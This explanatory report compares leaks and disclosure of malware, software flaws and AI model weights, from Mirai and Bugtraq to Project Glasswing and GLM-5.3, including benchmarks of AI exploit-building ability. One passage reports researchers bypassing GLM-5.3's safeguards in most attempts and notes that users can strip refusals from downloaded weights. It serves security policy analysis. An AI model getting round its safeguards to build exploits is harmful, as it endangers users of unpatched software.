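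Criminals were using Mirai before its source code became public. It took over cameras, routers and other household devices by trying a list of 62 factory-set usernames and passwords, then used the devices to flood websites with traffic. One of its creators posted the code on a hackers' forum on 30 September 2016, apparently so that having a copy would no longer incriminate anyone. Three weeks later, other people used a Mirai botnet to disrupt Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. In late November, a variant that exploited a flaw in routers knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline.

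*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) traced the control servers to 33 separate groups with no shared infrastructure. The number of infected devices peaked at about 600,000 two months after the code's release, compared with 200,000 to 300,000 for much of September. The FBI caught the three people who wrote Mirai, and they pleaded guilty in 2017, but by then others could run the code without them.

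Defenders learned from Mirai's code which passwords it tried and how infected devices talked to their control servers. Researchers could then pose as infected devices and record the orders for more than 15,000 attacks over five months. They could also recognise Mirai's scans by a quirk in how it numbered its messages. None of this changed the passwords on devices already in people's homes. Laws banning easily guessed default passwords on new devices have since taken effect in California, in 2020, and Britain, in 2024.

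In September 2021, someone who claimed to be a developer for the Babuk ransomware gang posted its code on a Russian-language forum. The leak included programs for encrypting Windows computers and VMware ESXi servers. A single ESXi server can run dozens of a company's systems. By October, an attacker known as Tortilla was using a version of Babuk. In May 2023, the security company SentinelOne identified ten ransomware families whose ESXi programs came from Babuk. It thought the leak had enabled attacks on these servers by gangs that might have lacked the expertise to write a working program themselves.

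The leaked files also contained decryption keys for some of Babuk's victims, and the antivirus company Avast released a free recovery tool in late October 2021. After Dutch police arrested the person behind Tortilla, Avast was able to extend the tool to Tortilla's victims because the attacker had used one key for all of them. Babuk's other descendants generated their own keys, so the leak did not help most of their victims.

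It's hard to say how many of these attacks the releases caused. Some of the ten gangs would have bought or written another program, and people were already building botnets from household devices before Mirai. But the reuse was fast, and much of it came from people who had not written anything comparable. Defenders did benefit from reading the code, but mostly after the first victims had been hit. They can expect to learn less from reading a leaked model, since nobody can look through its weights for a weak key or a list of passwords.

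### LLaMA escapes in a week

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. It offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. By 3 March somebody had posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. A week later Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but the notices made little difference. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

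Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An employee of one of its early customers posted a compressed copy of a model the company had shared. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the copy was genuine and said it carried a watermark. Like the customer identifier in Cobalt Strike's files, a watermark can help identify who leaked a copy, which may discourage future leaks, but it doesn't get the copy back.

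In both cases the developer had given outsiders the file itself. A developer who does that has to trust every recipient's staff and security. Approving each recipient individually offers little protection, because a single leak can release copies that the developer cannot recall.

### Tracing a model that runs privately

Leaked weights are as hard to recall as a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, and much harder to trace in use. A model on a private computer can read stolen documents, look for flaws in source code or write an exploit without contacting anybody, so investigators have no counterpart to the Beacon server to find by scanning. A later version from the developer would not make the old one easy to spot either, because people can seldom tell reliably from text or code which model produced it.

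Some uses leave traces. Mandiant mentions two malicious programs, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query language models while they run. A large model won't fit inside a small program on a victim's computer, so such malware has to send its requests elsewhere. PROMPTSTEAL sent them to an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, through the hosting company Hugging Face, which could cut off the account. An attacker could run the model on a private server instead, but malware that kept contacting it would give investigators an address to look for, as Beacon does. Whoever wrote the attack, the intruder usually still needs infrastructure to control the victim's machines. Police can keep seizing that infrastructure, but this stops only one intrusion and doesn't affect the model.

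Hardware is another constraint, though a modest one for organised criminals such as ransomware gangs. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model with 753 billion weights, takes up about 377 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight, so a machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips could hold it. At $2 per chip-hour, renting one would cost $16 an hour, or about $12,000 for a month of continuous use, which is enough to deter a casual attacker. The rental company would also have the customer's payment details, even if it didn't know what the customer was running. Cheaper computers can run models of this size slowly, and smaller models need far less hardware, so the constraint will weaken as small models become more capable.

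### Whether restriction was futile

Cobalt Strike and LLaMA both leaked, as one would expect from Alec Muffett's argument against trying to secure model weights. The restriction on LLaMA delayed wider access by a week, which was too short for anyone to prepare.

The restrictions on Cobalt Strike achieved more. The product came out in 2012, but the National Crime Agency dates its popularity with criminals to the mid-2010s, and even then they usually had an older version. Vetting may explain only part of that delay, because criminals also had to discover that they wanted the tool. But vetting also made unauthorised copies recognisable, which later gave Fortra grounds to sue and let Google write rules that did not affect customers. Fortra could not have made its copyright claim over cracked copies if Mudge had given the product away under a free licence.

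Little of that later recovery would be possible with weights, so most of the benefit of restricting a model has to come before the leak. How long the restriction lasts probably depends on how many people hold the file. Meta gave its weights to many recipients, and its restriction lasted a week. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has a better chance of preventing a leak for months, and defenders would have to spend those months patching. Cobalt Strike's vendor never had to plan for a patching period, because its product helped intruders move around a network and did not come with a list of flaws that somebody could fix in advance.

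## Full disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a vulnerability to everyone at once, sometimes before a patch exists. Its supporters know that attackers will read the details too, but they expect publication to make the software's maker fix the flaw sooner, after which the details are much less useful to attackers. Several arguments for publishing AI models come from this practice, including the warning against "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing about a weakness.

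Most researchers now prefer coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker first and publish after a patch or an agreed deadline. The evidence favors this compromise over immediate publication. Both practices depend on someone being able to fix the flaw.

### Why researchers began to publish

In 1988, after the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, the US government funded a response centre called CERT at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers could report flaws to CERT, which passed them to the software's maker and kept quiet until a patch was ready. Even then, its advisories seldom explained how a flaw worked. Some makers took months or years to respond, and others never did. Meanwhile, administrators kept running vulnerable machines, and intruders traded details of the flaws among themselves.

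Software makers had little reason to fix flaws quickly. Their customers suffered most of the damage from a break-in, and few people would blame a company for a flaw they had never heard of. Repairs also took engineers away from features that sold the product. Publication changed this by showing customers, journalists and competitors that a flaw existed and that the maker had not fixed it.

Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 so that people could discuss flaws openly, including how to exploit them. Some researchers also published working exploits, because software makers tended to dismiss written descriptions as theoretical. L0pht, a Boston hacker group, mocked this response with the slogan "Making the theoretical practical since 1992".

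Software makers objected that the published details helped criminals. In October 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through Microsoft's software, Scott Culp of the company's security response centre called full disclosure "information anarchy". Microsoft had already released patches for the flaws the worms used, but many customers hadn't installed them. The worms were therefore evidence both that published details help criminals and that releasing a patch isn't enough to protect customers.

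By 2000, supporters and critics of full disclosure were both moving towards deadlines. That year a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave software makers five working days to reply to a report before the researcher could publish the flaw. In October CERT, whose secrecy had helped prompt the creation of the Bugtraq mailing list, said it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the maker had a patch.

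### Google's 90-day deadline

In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It gives every maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. On 13 October 2014 it reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 to Microsoft, which planned to release a patch on 13 January 2015. Microsoft asked Google to wait, but Google published on 11 January, when the 90 days ran out. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk for the sake of two days. The next month Google introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for makers with a patch on the way.

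In 2021 Project Zero adopted its current "90+30" policy. If the maker fixes the flaw within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Willis (2021), writing for the team, acknowledged concerns about opportunistic attacks soon after publication, but thought the benefits to defenders outweighed the risks.

The latest revision, in July 2025, addresses another delay, which arises when a product contains components from other companies. A chip designer may fix a flaw in its driver, but a phone's owner is safe only after the phone maker has added the fix to an update and the owner has installed it. Willis (2025) calls the time between the chip designer's fix and the phone maker's update the "upstream patch gap". Project Zero therefore now announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected,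 who received the report and when the deadline expires. It withholds technical details at that stage to avoid helping attackers.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier liked the pressure the new policy adds on vendors but pointed out that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in a competitor's product.

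### One flaw from report to repair

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a recent Windows flaw whose handling shows how the process should work. The team reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 July 2026. Its policy called for a public alert about a week later and for full details on 21 October if Microsoft had not produced a patch. Microsoft released one on 11 August. The policy then gave users until about 10 September to install it before the technical details came out.

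An attacker who already knew about the flaw could have used it against any vulnerable Windows computer until 11 August. After that, each installed update removed one more target. Someone who learned of the flaw from the details published in September could attack only the computers whose owners had not updated. Publication therefore does the most good when updates are automatic and the least when nobody maintains the computers.

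Other makers are slower. Project Zero reported a flaw in PowerVR, a graphics technology that Imagination licenses to chip makers, on 27 February 2026. Imagination fixed it 101 days later, on 8 June, but Project Zero does not know when the fix first reached a user. By 3 November, makers had fixed 57 of the flaws on Project Zero's 2026 list, and the team could give that date for only 11 of them.

The Blaster worm spread in 2003 through a flaw that many users had not patched. Polish researchers had reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which released a patch on 16 July. Another group published an exploit on 25 July. Blaster appeared on 11 August, 26 days after the patch, and infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

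### Whether pressure speeds up patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies. Patches also came faster when CERT had handled the report, perhaps because CERT had better contacts.

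Researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so the estimated effect of disclosure on patching depends on how well the statistics adjust for differences between public and private flaws. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data released by Arora's team, covering flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, software makers took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. The post suggests that researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that makers gave those priority.

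The author then fitted a Cox model, which estimates how each feature of a flaw changes the rate at which patches appear. He concluded that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a later version of the model. The first conclusion appears to have the sign backwards. In a Cox model, a positive coefficient means the patch tends to come sooner. The printed coefficients are positive for severe flaws and open-source makers, as one would expect, but the average effect of private disclosure is also positive. Unless the author labelled that variable backwards, private reports got faster patches on average, as in the raw data. Both models also fit the data poorly. Arora and his co-authors may still be right about the direction of the effect, but the figure of 29 days deserves little weight.

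Project Zero's record is consistent with Arora's estimate. Fixes could take six months when the team started in 2014, but makers later met the 90-day deadline for 97.7% of its reports, according to SoftwareReviews' *Project Zero Extends Its Vulnerability Disclosure Agreement to 90 Days*. In the 2026 list, the 57 fixed flaws had a median repair time of 42 days, and makers fixed 54 of them within 90 days. Six more flaws had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Another 44 were unfixed but still within the deadline, so the final median may be higher.

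There is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, and software makers have also improved their patching for other reasons. But a maker that expects publication on day 90 has a reason to act quickly on every report, and the details of a flaw seldom come out before its patch.

### Attacks before and after publication

Faster patches are not enough to justify publication if it also brings more attacks. Suppose a maker would take 120 days to patch a flaw reported privately, and attackers who already know about it break into two systems a day. That makes 240 break-ins. If instant publication brings the patch forward by 29 days, attackers have only 91 days, but they need just 2.64 break-ins a day to reach the same total. In general, instant publication reduces break-ins before the patch only if

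$$\frac{a_1}{a_0} < \frac{t_0}{t_1}$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the daily numbers of break-ins without and with publication, and $t_0$ and $t_1$ are the days until the patch. Here a rise in attacks of about a third would cancel the benefit.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attacks on honeypots, computers that researchers set up for intruders to attack. Public, patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or public, unpatched ones. Releasing a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. A patch can disclose a flaw because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A software maker therefore can't keep a flaw entirely secret while repairing it on millions of computers.

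In a 2015 study, Ransbotham and Mitra compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure, using intrusion records from 2006 and 2007 for a security provider's clients. Under full disclosure, the first attacks came sooner, attacks spread faster, and they reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. According to a summary from Temple University, the attacks moved earlier in the flaw's life, which became shorter but more intense. This is bad for organisations that patch slowly but may be only slightly worse for those that patch immediately.

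The effect was larger when researchers reported many flaws at once, possibly because security staff were already overloaded. That finding may matter more now that AI models can produce many reports, although the data are almost 20 years old.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Eleven of these were not previously known to have been used this way. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000.

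Both sides of the debate can cite these results. Secrecy had not protected the victims of those 18 flaws, but disclosure let many more attackers exploit them. The largest increases in attacks started from very small numbers, and the sample contains only flaws that someone was already exploiting. Most flaws are never exploited, so the 312 days can't be taken as typical.

Attackers have become faster since then. Mandiant put the average time between a patch and the first known attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. Among flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 29% on or before the day of publication, up from about 24% in 2024. Delaying publication would not have kept those flaws secret from everyone. For the rest, a 30-day period to install patches helps only if attackers need longer than that to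 work out the flaw from the patch.

### Whether finding flaws makes software safer

The case for looking for flaws depends on how many there are. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and attackers find 100 of them a year. If a defender finds one at random, there is perhaps a 1% chance that attackers would have found it that year, but they will certainly learn of it from the patch and the publicity. If the program has only 200 flaws, the chance is 50% and the search looks much more worthwhile.

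In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined how quickly people had found flaws in several operating systems and could not show that the rate fell as the software aged. He argued that software may have so many flaws that finding some does not noticeably reduce the supply, in which case disclosing them may do more harm than good.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), they traced 140 flaws, found over seven and a half years, to the version that introduced each one. This let them separate old code from new code, which might otherwise have hidden any improvement. They found that 62% of the flaws predated the first version they studied, and that people were finding those old flaws less often over time. Progress was slow, though, as half of the old flaws took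 at least 2.6 years to find.

Ozment and Schechter had better data, but OpenBSD is an unusually careful project, so Rescorla may still be right about software that grows quickly and gets less attention. AI could change this, because a model that finds most of a program's flaws within weeks would deplete them much faster than people did, provided that the maintainers can fix them and do not add new ones just as quickly.

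### Why the norm transfers poorly to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that disclosure works for software partly because flaws are quick to patch, and partly because attackers have a good chance of finding the same flaws themselves. Publication does more harm than good if defenders can't do much with the knowledge and many attackers are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use it but not to discover it.

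Shevlane and Dafoe expected this to happen more often with AI research than with software flaws, because AI can imitate people and so interferes with how people deal with one another. Detecting AI-generated material is only a partial remedy. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that could both write fake news articles and detect them. When they removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. A detector for imitated voices might work in a laboratory, but using it widely could mean monitoring everyone's calls and falsely flagging some of them.

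The two authors also doubted that defenders needed publication as much as people assumed. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers who could probably discover the techniques themselves. The two authors concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, but called their analysis preliminary.

Their argument looks too pessimistic for models that help with hacking, because the weaknesses there are in software, which developers can often patch. But releasing weights differs from reporting a flaw. A report to Microsoft identifies the product and the flaw, whereas after a weights release someone has to run the model against each program, check the results, contact each maker and wait for each flaw to be repaired separately. A large company can do this work for its own products. A volunteer who maintains a small library may receive more reports than one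 person can handle, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

The weakness that fraud exploits is people's trust in a familiar voice or a well-written message. A bank can require staff to ring back on a known number before they move money, but nobody can send that change to every family with an elderly relative. Biological weaknesses are even harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there was no vaccine for HIV, and knowing how to make a pathogen does not necessarily help anyone make a vaccine. A deadline could not work in either case as it does for Microsoft, because no single organisation is responsible for the repair.

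Supporters reply that release can still force society to prepare. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous and criticised OpenAI for holding it back. When his own team published a model, he accepted that there were dangers but said they were a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to expose and guard against misuse. The history of Bugtraq gives this argument some support, since software makers had often ignored warnings that came without details.

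Shevlane and Dafoe answer that raising the alarm helps only if people don't already know about the danger and can do something about it. A developer may also be able to raise the alarm without releasing the weights, by demonstrating what the model does or giving defenders access first. Whether such a warning is enough depends on whether the people who need to act believe it.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

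A current case tests this in a field where repair is slow. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). Organisations can't fix them by correcting a few lines of code and have to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

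The two companies have not said which methods are affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the most common public-key methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice and the National Security Agency's announcement of 2 December, which told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that these operators already faced a deadline of 1 January.

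Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the government published the first post-quantum standards in 2024 and that official deadlines for adopting them run as late as 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If two rich and well-informed companies need that long, a 90-day disclosure deadline would expire while most organisations were still vulnerable.

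Even a finished migration can't protect encrypted data that was copied beforehand. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting such data in the hope of reading it later. A Windows flaw becomes less useful to attackers as people install the patch, but a method for breaking old encryption stays useful for as long as the recorded secrets matter.

The companies have therefore restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was still choosing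 and testing post-quantum replacements.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes this from slowing research. She argues that people trust a cipher because others have tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI companies. This implies that secrecy can only delay wider knowledge of these weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in more cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

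So far the warning has worked without publication of the details. Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible, and British officials confirmed that the undisclosed finding exists. Outsiders have to take the finding on trust, much as they did with CERT's advisories before Bugtraq. This time, however, some of the companies that must make the repairs have been briefed and are asking others to hurry. It is too early to know whether smaller organisations will follow the advice.

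This approach would be much harder with open weights. If either company had published the model that found the weaknesses, keeping the method secret would achieve little, because others could use the model to find it again. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but users could remove such safeguards from a downloaded model. The two companies also do not control how long the head start lasts, because it could end whenever another developer publishes a model that can make the same discovery.

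## Delayed and staged releases of AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their cryptographic findings so that defenders could prepare. Developers have applied the same idea to whole models by publishing weaker versions first, giving a model to selected defenders, or announcing a model and holding back its weights for a while. Like coordinated disclosure, these policies are meant to give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers gain the same capability. Defenders got a head start in 2026, but they found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them.

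### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million weights. It worried that people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers access to the larger versions.

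*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described the results. OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums but no direct evidence of misuse, and the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of ten. The full version scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so the last step of the release added little. Another group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too unreliable to use alone.

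Two graduate students at Brown University had meanwhile trained their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They published it in August, so OpenAI's policy delayed access to a model of that size by about six months.

The lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any, since GPT-2 may not have been much use to criminals. There was also no obvious fix to make during the delay, and the detector was a poor substitute for one.

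### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a better candidate for a staged release because its main danger was its ability to find and exploit software flaws, which people can often repair. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave it to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to safety (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

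The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had patched both before the announcement. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from the description of the flaw. The hash does not reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description has not changed.

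Anthropic widened access in stages. In May it let partners share their findings publicly, which its original confidentiality terms had not allowed (ITPro, *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*). On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and in October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify.

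By late May the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical (Anthropic's 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical. Anthropic's update gave no total for the partners' repairs. Repairing flaws can take considerable work even for a well-staffed organisation. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) estimates that Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox took more than 100 developers about two months.

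### From findings to patches

Much more is known about the open-source projects that Anthropic itself scanned, because the company publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
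| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The first row counts everything that Claude models flagged. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says this checking is the slowest step. It sent about 3,200 reports to maintainers without this checking, often because the maintainers had asked for everything at once.

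Between the two dates, Anthropic reported more than six times as many flaws as maintainers patched. Many of the reports were recent, so the 12% will probably rise. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later, well beyond the usual 90 days. Some of the unpatched reports were presumably mistaken or duplicates, and Anthropic can miss unannounced patches, so the true backlog is smaller than this suggests.

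The security company VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, gave a harsher assessment. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), that is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws have a patch.

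VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but a successful head start for defenders would produce the same result, because they would have repaired the flaws before attackers found them. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are more worrying, because some of them probably mean that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, and attackers could do the same.

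Maintainers' experiences vary a great deal. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The developer known as pancake, who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2, had the opposite problem. He received 372 reports in one e-mail and spotted no false positives. He runs the project alone as a hobby, and its policy is to fix every known vulnerability within 24 hours.

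Companies that scan their own code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic's customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't need to persuade a volunteer to fix them. Funding maintainers might therefore improve open-source security more than earlier access to a better model would.

### GLM-5.3 and its two weeks

Z.ai chose a much shorter delay for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). But it had not intended to make the model so much better at building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

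Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and other partners helped with the tests. It describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as medium to high risk, whereas Axios reports that more than 1,000 were high or critical. Maintainers may dispute some of these findings, as Stenberg did with Anthropic's.

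The timetable pointed to publication on 28 August. The weights were not yet on Z.ai's page on the hosting site Hugging Face on 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Z.ai therefore very probably published the weights between 18 August and 17 September.

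Z.ai planned to use the delay to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It has published little about what the delay achieved. The model card released with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety tests.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's published model in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be more convincing. Stronger refusals would not have helped for long once people had the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. The model card later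 showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

The delay could do more good by giving maintainers time to repair the flaws in the ledger. Anthropic found in May that maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw discovered by Mythos Preview. At that speed, a maintainer who received a report on the day of the announcement would have finished the patch just as the weights came out, before most users had installed it. Z.ai may have reported many of the flaws earlier, which would have helped more than the delay did. It also offered to scan open-source projects at their maintainers' request.

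### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How long a head start lasts depends partly on how soon somebody publishes a comparable model. AISI estimated this delay in July 2026 by comparing open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest needed a specialist with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

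AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for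 hacking.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price matters to an attacker who can try many targets, though DeepSeek's price was low partly because its model was less capable.

The simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-run company. AISI also considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it had only a few such networks. It made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, which may have made the gap look slightly too large. Both open-weight models matched closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of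 the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, so the result didn't show how soon open-weight models would make similar jumps.

The American agency CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also places the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, which asks models to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's refusal tests. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, so it concludes that people could misuse the model at least as easily as these results suggest.

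### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 a month later but fell well short of the leading closed models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same tests. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

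GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos 5 than GLM-5.2 did. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score but below the 78% it listed for Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

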